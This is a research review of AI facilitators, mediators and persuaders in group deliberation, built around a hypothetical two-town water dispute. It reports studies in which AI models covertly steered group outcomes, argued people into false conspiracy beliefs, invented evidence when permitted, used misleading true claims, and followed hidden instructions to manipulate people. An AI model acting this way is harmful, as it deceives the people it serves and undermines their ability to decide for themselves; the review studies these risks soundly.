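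The larger shift also came from the facilitator that summarised less, which is hard to explain by anchoring. The difference between 5.5 and 3.8 points may be chance. The principles-based facilitator also spent much of its time checking whether the group agreed, which could draw attention to whichever split was leading. Or perhaps its requests for reasons helped the causes that people found easiest to defend, which would be a more legitimate kind of influence. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that a facilitator can't be assumed to be neutral just because it was told to be.

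### Helping a group without choosing for it

A facilitator can change a group's decision without doing anything wrong. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring decision with a correct answer. Each member knew different facts about the candidates, and the group had to combine these facts to identify the best one. An AI facilitator, which did not know who the best candidate was, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. With the facilitator, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed unanimously on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without it.

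That is a large change, but nobody in those groups would have reason to complain, because they wanted the best candidate and the AI helped them find that person using their own information. The shift in donations can't be defended in the same way, because there was no correct way to divide the money. The river dispute contains both kinds of question. There is no right answer to who should go short in a drought, but there is one to how much water the southern intake draws, and an AI that gets the engineers to pool their measurements is helping everyone.

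Sharing more information doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event. Each group had an AI facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message encouraging members to share information, or no help. Groups with the AI brought up about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no help. But 23 per cent of the AI groups chose the best city, compared with 30 per cent of groups with a human facilitator and 31 per cent of those with no help. These differences were not statistically significant. The task may have been harder than the hiring decision, because every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city.

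The human facilitators in that experiment were ordinary participants, so their results don't show what a professional would achieve. Their messages averaged nine words, compared with 79 for the AI, and they addressed a particular person in a quarter of their messages, while the AI did so in two-thirds. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) summarizes the research by Parisi's and Alsobay's teams as showing that AI facilitators rarely improve consensus but are "quietly steering outcomes". The charity experiment gives some support for the claim about steering, but Alsobay and colleagues found no significant effect on the final choice.

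Restating can also hide whose view the group is hearing. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports early findings from 24 groups in South Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups, the junior could send views privately to an AI, which paraphrased them and posted them as its own. Participation went up, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors tended to dismiss the messages, thinking they came from a machine, so the juniors watched the group ignore their views. In groups where the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the juniors felt less marginalised. Overall, final decisions matched the seniors' preferences in 80 per cent of cases. Human mediators sometimes present one side's proposal as their own, and these findings suggest that this could backfire when the mediator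 is an AI.

Private messages raise doubts even when it is clear who wrote them. In half of the facilitated groups in the hiring experiment, the AI wrote to each member separately. Those groups did as well as the ones in which everyone saw the same messages, but participants rated the AI less favourably, and one disliked that it "had different responses for every group member". A party to a dispute would have far more reason to worry about what the AI was telling the other side.

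An AI can avoid influencing what a group says about its options by helping people think before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 people in 391 groups of three, each of which discussed a controversial American policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with an AI instructed to stay strictly neutral. It asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without an AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

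From start to finish, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the AI group, 0.76 in the writing group and 0.79 in the video group. These totals did not differ significantly, but people who talked to the AI changed their minds more before the discussion (0.42 points, against 0.24 for those who watched the video) and less during it (0.55 against 0.70). Opinions within a group also converged most after the AI conversations.

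The researchers take the equal totals as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people, but the totals alone can't establish that. They would also be equal if one method moved everyone a point towards supporting a policy and another moved everyone a point towards opposing it. The direction of change didn't differ between the groups either, which matters more. This is decent evidence against a large push on these three policies, though a small one could have gone undetected.

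The charity facilitators were also instructed to be neutral, so the reflection AI's strict neutrality instructions probably don't explain the different results. Other differences between the tasks may matter more. The reflection AI asked each person about their own opinion and then left before the group met. It never repeated one member's proposal to the others, and the group did not have to agree on a number.

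Automated moderation that mainly manages the conversation has also produced reassuring results. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe a Stanford platform they developed that runs the queue of speakers, keeps groups to their agenda and prompts quiet people to speak. They report a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. But the platform still has some influence over content, because its private prompts can suggest arguments the group has hardly discussed.

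### AI agents as members of the group

An AI can change what a group agrees on even when it is a participant rather than the facilitator. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents took part on equal terms in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the members formed random pairs, and both partners wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw each other's sentence and earned more if the two were more similar. Over time, groups tended to settle on a shared description. The researchers varied the proportion of AI agents from none to three-quarters.

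When three of the 24 members were AI agents, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more similar than in an all-human group. With eight agents they were 23 per cent less similar, and with twelve they were 14.5 per cent less similar. With eighteen agents, similarity rose to slightly above the all-human level, but that group described the shape in terms of triangles and squares, while the group with three agents favoured words like "rabbit" and "sit". The people in the group with eighteen agents also agreed less with the description they ended up using.

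The agents had no instructions to push any particular description. They were copies of one model, so they started with similar sentences, and they changed their wording less than people did. Moving a little towards a partner's wording was a sensible way for a person to earn more money, and no single exchange was manipulative. But together, these small moves led the group to a description that its human members liked less.

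The experiment involved 127 people, but apparently only one group for each proportion of agents. Some of the differences may therefore reflect the particular people in a group, and the group with eighteen agents had only six people. Participants were also describing a shape, and people have stronger views about how to divide a river. Still, the result suggests a risk that examining only the mediator would miss. If both councils draft their messages with chatbots built on the same model as the mediator, that model will produce much of the text in the talks. An idea could then seem widely shared because three copies of the model keep repeating it.

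### When nobody meant to steer

The charity facilitators probably steered their groups, since the women's fund lost money under both of them. The case that they manipulated anyone is weaker. No one intended the fund to lose money, which rules out manipulation on any account that requires intention. Klenk's account doesn't require intention, but it does require that the influence exist because of its effect, as when an AI rewarded for signatures writes one-sided notes. Nothing rewarded the charity facilitators for taking money from the women's fund. They repeated and questioned proposals to help people coordinate, and the shift was a by-product. If that counted as manipulation, so would almost any facilitator's unnoticed flaw. Participants' trust in the facilitator doesn't make the flaw manipulative, but it does make it more harmful, because they are less likely to look for it.

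The praise for inclusiveness is more worrying. Developers often train language models on people's ratings, so a model may learn to thank everyone and mention each person by name because people like it. If this makes a group feel fairer without giving quiet members any more say, the model has learned to create a feeling of fairness whether or not that feeling is accurate. This is much closer to what Klenk means by indifference to reasons. In the charity experiment, though, the facilitators did not raise people's ratings for feeling heard, so the effect may be weaker than the written comments suggest.

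The operator's position changes once it knows that its AI is shifting outcomes. Suppose the company that runs the AI for Northbank and Southbank reviews several hundred past disputes and finds that the side the AI summarises first gets, on average, the equivalent of three more units of water. Until then, the company was honestly mistaken when it called its mediator neutral. If it keeps saying so, it is deceiving both towns about the quality they rely on most, even if it never wanted either of them to gain. And if it keeps the order because it likes who benefits, it is now steering the outcome intentionally and covertly.

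More likely, the company would leave things alone because customers are happy and changes cost money. It would not be aiming for the shift, so this would not be covert steering. But it would knowingly let one town bear a loss that the town doesn't know about, and it could no longer excuse itself by saying that nobody meant it to happen.

Some problems are easy to fix. When Bergen and Kraus noticed that their AI affirmed people too often, they rewrote its instructions so that it challenged vague answers and asked how a roommate might see things. In a second study, the rate of affirming messages fell from 36.6 to 16.8 per cent, slightly below the rate for professional mediators. The company could fix its own problem by randomly choosing which town to summarise first, which would remove the systematic advantage across many disputes. But Northbank and Southbank have only one dispute, so they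 might prefer to see both summaries side by side.

Other shifts have no obvious remedy. Nobody knows exactly why the women's fund lost out, and new instructions might move the loss to another charity. In such cases, the operator should at least tell people specifically what it has found. A town that learns that going second has left others about three units worse off can ask to go first or argue harder for its share, but it can't act on a notice that the AI "may influence outcomes". An exploratory result like the one in the charity experiment is too uncertain to require an operator to withdraw its facilitator, but it justifies repeating the comparison with a test designed to detect that shift.

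## AI that drafts a statement for both sides to endorse

An AI that repeats people's proposals during a discussion can shift the result, but one that writes the group's conclusion has more room to do so because it chooses which points to include and how to word them. The founding study of such systems is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), conducted at Google DeepMind. The researchers called their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement by exchanging reasons.

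### How the Habermas Machine works

Suppose five residents of Northbank and Southbank use the machine to discuss who should go short of water in a drought. The procedure takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each resident privately writes an opinion. People in the experiments had five minutes for this and wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements.
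3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the 16, going by what that resident wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and keeps the winner. It runs steps 2 to 4 several times, so that the residents have a few statements to choose from.
5. The residents rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each resident privately writes a critique of the winner, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way.
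7. The residents rank the revisions, then choose between the best revision and the best first draft.

The residents know that an algorithm writes the statements. They never talk to each other.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares every pair of statements by counting how many people prefer each. A statement that beats all the others wins, and a further procedure picks the winner if none does. For example, five residents might rank the statements "Northbank should cut first", "Southbank should cut first" and "The towns should share the cuts fairly". Two want Northbank to cut first and like the opposite least, two have the reverse ranking, and the fifth prefers fair sharing. Fair sharing then beats each rival by three votes to two, although only one resident ranks it first. The winning statement is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't specify who goes without water.

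The model that predicts rankings was trained on the rankings of earlier participants. It gives each statement a score for each person. If one statement scores *d* higher than another, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 1 means about 73 per cent. The model that writes the candidate statements was trained on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.

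### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

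The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators', at 126 words against 105, and people tended to favour longer statements, but they still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The human mediators were amateurs and this comparison had no critique stage, so it shows that the machine drafts slightly better than a motivated beginner.

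Critiques improved the drafts. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank revisions, some of which ignored those critiques. The revisions that used the critiques ranked higher.

People's own positions also moved. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group of five split four to one scores 60 points and one split three to two scores 20. Among 1,692 people in the three main rounds of testing, agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one round, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

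The researchers measured how much weight the minority got with software that places a text on a line between "yes" and "no". The minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts and 0.36 after the critiques. If the majority's opinions averaged 80 on a scale of 100 and the minority's averaged 20, this increase would move the statement from about 63 to about 58.

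So the critiques gave dissenters more than their proportional share of the text. But people more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. The measure also doesn't show whether a statement kept the minority's main argument, because a draft can score 58 by including that argument or just by sounding lukewarm.

### What changed people's minds

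People in these groups might have changed their minds because they learned each other's reasons or because the draft persuaded them. To separate the two, Tessler and colleagues had 372 other people read and rate one another's opinions without seeing a group statement. Agreement among these participants did not change. This is good evidence that reading other people's opinions was not enough to increase agreement, and that the drafts, or the work of judging them, contributed to it.

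The study doesn't show how participants came to change their views. A good draft can turn five rambling paragraphs into an argument people can follow, so that they still learn from each other's reasons. A draft written as what "we" believe can also pull a doubtful resident towards the group, whether or not the reasons are any good. Writing a critique might change people's minds too. The comparison group had no draft and no critique stage, so the design can't separate these effects. That group also had no conversation, because its members couldn't reply to or question each other's opinions.

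People who endorsed the final statement more strongly also moved further towards the others' original positions. The researchers take this as a sign that a good statement helps people shift, but people who were already changing their minds would also be more likely to endorse it. In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from the procedure rather than from anything specific to AI.

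The researchers also checked whether groups moved further towards the majority when more of the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is reassuring, but the measure is rough. The positions the software assigned to people's written opinions correlated at only 0.64 with the positions people reported, and the measure would miss a draft that slanted the discussion by leaving something out.

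The same uncertainty affects the study's virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Every group used the machine, so we can't know what would have happened without it. People can drift in one direction without an AI mediator. In the self-reflection experiment by Li and colleagues, participants across all three conditions moved an average of about a third of a point on a seven-point scale against police facial recognition. The assembly's shifts are therefore weak evidence either way on whether the machine steered participants.

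A cleaner test would give every group the same text but describe it to some as the group's common view and to others as one participant's summary. If the first description shifted people's views more, the appearance of consensus would explain part of the shift.

### Where a draft can steer

The wording of the question can steer people before anyone writes an opinion. The DeepMind team wrote 175 sample questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more and kept about 5,500 after removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this leaves the agenda to an AI and its designers. One sample question was whether it would be good to "further increase taxes for corporations", where "further" can imply that these taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that participants could choose their own questions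 and still use the machine. In the river dispute they would need to, because a question like "How much water should Northbank give up in a drought?" presupposes that Northbank should give up some, which is part of the dispute.

Approval is a harder problem, because the system depends on it. When the researchers tested the machine's parts separately, the simulated vote contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. People may approve of a statement because it captures their reasons, but also because it is polished, flattering or too vague to object to, and training on approval rewards all of these qualities. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that developers should judge such systems by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction, and look for ways to avoid false consensus.

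Rankings also show only how statements compare with each other, so one of the 16 candidates wins even if all of them are bad. In the experiments, people also rated how strongly they agreed with each statement, which partly made up for this weakness. Any real use of the machine should include these ratings.

The Habermas Machine's drafting comes close to manipulation on Klenk's account, because the system selects wording that people are likely to endorse, whether or not it shows them any reasons. But participants can read and criticise the whole text. If they also know how the wording is selected, very little about the influence is hidden.

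A draft can also win approval by omitting a hard disagreement, as "share the cuts fairly" does, or by dropping an unpopular view altogether. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that 18 language models systematically under-represented minority views when they summarised 3,000 opinions collected on ten public questions. These models had no simulated vote or critique stage, so the result doesn't contradict the Habermas Machine's better record, but it is a warning against replacing the machine with an ordinary chatbot. Using another chatbot to check the summaries would not help much, because off-the-shelf models' ratings of them never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings.

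Finally, people may adopt a view because they have read a fluent summary of it. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on disputed topics. Those who saw an AI summary at the top ended up closer to its position than those who saw none. The researchers had deliberately slanted the summaries, and they tested search pages rather than group discussions. But a statement that claims to speak for the reader's own group could plausibly be more persuasive than a search result.

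### Is agreement the right goal?

Palomo Hernández mainly objects that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the purpose of deliberation. For Habermas, people who deliberate have to be open to agreement but may not reach it, and any conclusion they do reach stays open to challenge. The machine can't report that a group's positions are irreconcilable, because it always returns a winning statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the scholar Volpe's similar argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views through discussion.

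The other objection is that participants never exchange reasons. Each of them writes and ranks alone, over two rounds. Palomo Hernández argues that when someone's position changes, it is because an algorithm has predicted what they will find acceptable, not because another citizen has persuaded them. Palomo Hernández and Oleart add that treating democracy's troubles as technical problems takes the politics out of them and bypasses the organisations, such as unions and parties, through which people usually press their claims. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should also strengthen the human relationships in deliberation.

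Palomo Hernández worked from the published design and did not observe anyone using the machine. The claim that only an algorithm can explain the changes of position goes too far, since the drafts contain other participants' reasons. But the point about exchange is strong. A Southbank engineer who doubts Northbank's figures can criticise the draft, but she can't ask Northbank where the figures came from.

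Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) answer much of this in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They use "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion without necessarily believing them. A group statement can also include the group's disagreements, which can then serve as an agenda for the next meeting. The AI's statements are only proposals, which people can amend or reject. Writing in private frees people from the pressure to please others, and participants in the 2024 experiments almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

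They also accept that a fully private process does little to build trust or empathy, and that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail if the people carrying it out don't trust each other. They don't know how much this affects the quality of a proposal or whether people stick to it.

The distinction between accepting and believing is a good answer for mediation, because Northbank can accept a sentence as a basis for talks and still think it is wrong. It is a weaker answer for the experiments, where people's own positions moved. The machine can write "we disagree about droughts", but it is rewarded only for writing something people will rank highly, not for finding the disagreement that matters most.

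Tessler and colleagues warn that maximising endorsement among thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables ten at a time, so that residents can inspect the statements at every level.

They also point out that the machine is designed on the assumption that people are sincere. That was reasonable in an experiment where nothing depended on the result. In a real dispute, a private opinion is also a bargaining move, and a town that expects the draft to fall between the two sides' positions has an incentive to overstate its demands.

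### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part through the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations.

Participants answered questions anonymously online and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could vote on everything, so software estimated the missing votes. It then scored each answer by the lowest level of agreement in any group. An answer supported by 95 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another scores 40, so it ranks below an answer supported by 70 and 65 per cent, which scores 65. A second method, borrowed from the fact-checking feature on the social network X, identified answers whose support didn't depend on which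 side people were on. A version of GPT-4 combined the best answers into clear statements, keeping the participants' own words where possible. Everyone then voted on those statements, and this final vote was counted without AI.

Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first went through these steps separately. Because of the imbalance of power, the organisers had the Israeli Jews go first, without any sign of goodwill from the others. Each group listed things it would not accept from the other side. The Israeli Jews' list included justifying the attack of October 7th, and some people worried that this would rule out any discussion of its causes. At a small meeting, Israelis and Palestinians settled the matter by distinguishing a justification, which claims that the attack was morally right, from an explanation of what led to it. Palomo Hernández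 finds this kind of conversation between the parties missing from the Habermas Machine.

Reviewers from both sides checked the questions, the AI's statements and the results. Participants could use Hebrew, Arabic or English, and native speakers chose between versions of the AI's instructions without knowing which was which. The final scores gave each group equal influence, regardless of how many of its members took part.

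About 120 people joined the final round. They produced five demands for world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent support in every group, and ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region each had at least 84 per cent support. Support was lowest for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, and highest, at 96 per cent, for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

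It is impressive that this worked in the middle of a war, when many people doubted that a joint dialogue was possible. But the figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the participants had chosen to work for peace and so were far more likely to agree than Israelis and Palestinians in general. The statements reached the final vote because the software had already picked out ideas with support on all sides, and the organisers published only some of the results. There was also no comparison with a process that didn't use AI. The process clearly saved time, since the drafting took hours instead of the months that such negotiations over wording can take.

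Konya and colleagues themselves warn that ranking statements by agreement favours bland ones. People can agree to "recognize both sides' trauma" without giving anything up, but negotiators of a peace treaty have to settle where the border runs. Whether such a group could commit people who did not take part is a separate question about consent.

### When AI agents take part for people

Both of these systems ask people for their views and let them vote on the result. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents can give views and vote on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It regularly looks through the open discussions and joins those its notes seem to cover. There it writes an opinion for the user, ranks the proposed group statements and sometimes adds one. The Schulze method then picks the current winner.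 Users can inspect and change anything their agent has done, but they may not know that a discussion took place.

The agents sounded more like each other than their users did. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may have been unusual, but the pattern suggests that the model gave default answers where it lacked information about the user. If so, some of the agreement between agents comes from their similar software rather than from their users' views.

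The earlier experiment in which people and AI agents described an abstract shape supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues found that when agents made up a third of the group, they contributed 61 per cent of the words in the group's final vocabulary.

Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own system, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A weekly email shows each user one action by their agent that seems likely to misrepresent them, but nothing happens if they ignore it.

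The Habermas Machine uses predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show people, who then vote. On Habermolt, the agent's ranking counts as the vote, so a statement can win before any human has read it. Some of these votes aren't even predictions, because the site places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent next reviews its ranking.

Delegation doesn't solve the problem of blandness either. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, with two language models as judges. Habermolt's own method did best at reflecting the agents' views, but the judges gave it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on the result. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed sharply about how well its statements represented the participants. The comparison covered only ten discussions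 and no human rated the statements, so the exact scores matter less than the trade-off between reflecting people's views and giving policymakers something they can act on.

Northbank's council could still use such an agent to compare hundreds of possible drought schedules overnight and pick the three most promising. But the councillors would have to read and vote on those three themselves, because the agent's guess that they would agree doesn't count as their agreement.

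## Open persuasion and hidden aims in AI conversations

An AI mediator can argue with a party directly, as well as influence it through summaries and drafts. It might openly tell Northbank's council that 50 units of water is a fair share, and answer every objection. Or it might have secret instructions to get the council to agree to 50 units, and follow them while seeming only to help the council think. Researchers have tested both kinds of conversation on tens of thousands of people, usually about politics, money or health. They have found that AI is very good at open argument, but it is much less clear how much more persuasive a hidden aim makes it.

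### Arguing in the open

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

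| Persuader | Extra movement towards the proposal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the proposals they expected to argue best. They were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of the 56 then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement after coaching was too small to distinguish from chance.

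The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were.

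That last figure is a correlation, and slowing the AI down changed several things at once. Shorter, slower messages give people more time to think of objections. But *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, also points to information as the main cause. Roughly halving the length of the AI's messages did not detectably weaken its effect, but telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened it sharply.

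Persuasion that relies on factual claims is not necessarily honest, because the claims don't have to be true to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. They also found that whether people felt their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

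The pace is a problem too. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a councillor would hear a new one about every 23 seconds, and she couldn't check them that fast even if each came with a source. An AI mediator could argue openly for 50 units and still make claims faster than the council could assess them. It would be fairer to put the five or six most important claims in writing and let the council's engineer review them overnight.

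The AI also persuaded people to donate small sums of money. In the fourth experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes had worn off five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

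### Arguing for something false

If people can't tell true claims from false ones, an AI should be able to convince them of a false claim about as easily as it can correct one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

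In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. With the ordinary version, the changes were similar, at 12.9 and 11.9 points respectively. On average, the AI had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth, though arguing against a theory more often produced very large changes in belief. People also thought the AI that promoted a theory was about as unbiased as the one that argued against it.

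The researchers then told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It remained about as effective at arguing against the theories (11.0 points), but its effect when arguing for them fell to 4.6 points. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to argue for a theory, it failed to do so, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it argued for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of what it had been before.

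For a mediator, the remaining 4.6 points matter as much as the fall. The model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context, which psychologists call paltering. Before the researchers added the accuracy rule, the ordinary model raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. The AI's true but misleading claim about Southbank's record in court was also paltering.

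An accuracy rule would probably do less for the two towns than it did in this experiment. GPT-4o's training data covered the moon landings and the September 11th attacks extensively, so it could usually identify false claims about them. Its only information about Southbank's warehouses would be what someone had told it. Many of the claims that matter in a negotiation are also predictions, such as "The blockade would collapse within a week." These aren't yet accurate or inaccurate, so the rule would have to require the AI to give its evidence and state how uncertain it was.

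The choice of model also made a large difference. In a further experiment, the researchers gave four models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by between 16 and 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction, argued against the theories and lowered belief by 14 points. Because developers' safeguards differ so much, a town that wants to know whether its mediator would lie on request needs to check the particular model it uses.

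After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and had a second AI rebut the first one's false claims. Belief in the theories dropped to nearly six points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes, before anyone had acted on the belief. If Northbank learns the truth about Southbank's supplies a year after signing, it will correct its beliefs but may not get its water back.

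### Softening feelings towards opponents

A mediator between two towns may care less about changing residents' opinions than about getting them to stop despising the other town. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether arguing with an AI can do this. In the study, 527 American Democrats and Republicans did written exercises about issues such as postal voting. Most talked to a chatbot, typically for about 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some chatbot users defended their own view while the AI opposed it. Others argued against their own view while the AI defended it.

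The main measure was the gap between how people rated those who agreed with them on the issue and those who disagreed. The gap shrank more among people who defended their own view than among devil's advocates, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected devil's advocates to soften more, as students do in classroom debates. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a devil's advocate who watches a fluent AI defend what she already believes has little reason to reconsider. Devil's advocates softened more when the AI treated the conversation as a joint discussion instead of a contest, but the tone made no significant difference to people who defended their own view.

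Suppose a mediator asks Northbank's councillors to argue Southbank's case for an hour, hoping they will understand it better. The experiment suggests that the AI should not play the role of Northbank while they do this. It might do more good for the AI to argue Southbank's case itself and let the councillors respond.

When participants came back two weeks later to discuss a new issue, the gap between their ratings of the two sides had widened again. Because the issue was different, this doesn't show whether they had kept any goodwill towards their opponents on the first one. A third of the participants had also dropped out, and the essay group was too small for a firm comparison between talking to an AI and writing alone.

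Zhu and colleagues told participants that the study was collecting data for AI training, and revealed only afterwards that it was about attitudes towards opponents. Psychologists often withhold a study's purpose so that participants don't give the answers they think the researchers want, and an ethics board approved the plan. A mediator who gave the two councils a similar cover story would be steering them covertly, even if the motive was kind.

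An AI mediator may not need a hidden aim to reduce animosity. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), people spent five minutes talking with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. They were told to learn how that side thinks about immigration, while others discussed whether cats or dogs are better. The conversations with the simulated partisan reduced animosity even though people knew what they were there to learn. But a chatbot playing a typical resident of Southbank could misrepresent the real residents, who would have good reason to object.

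### Covert goals

Akbulut and colleagues tested hidden aims directly, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The AI, Gemini 3 Pro, secretly tried to get people to support or oppose a public policy, put more of an imaginary investment into either a safe or a risky fund, or prefer one of two invented food supplements. About a third of the participants talked to a version told to manipulate them, and about a third talked to a version told not to deceive them. The rest only read information cards.

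A second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of responses from the version told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent from the version told not to deceive. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act in these conversations. Both did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to agree to sign a petition.

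The cards were as one-sided as the AI, giving only arguments in favour of a policy when the AI's goal was to win support for it. The experiment therefore measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, and would have missed any influence the two had in common. Akbulut and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios. Suppose 30 out of 100 card readers change sides, and 40 out of 100 people who talk to the AI do. The odds of changing sides are 30 to 70, or 0.43, with the cards and 40 to 60, or 0.67, with the AI, so the ratio is about 1.6. If someone then writes better cards that get 40 people to change sides, the ratio falls to 1 even though the AI is as persuasive as before.

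Something like this may have happened with the supplements. Compared with the cards, the AI did best on investments and worst on health, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The health cards were written as reviews from focus groups, which may have been unusually convincing. People also found the AI duller and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious.

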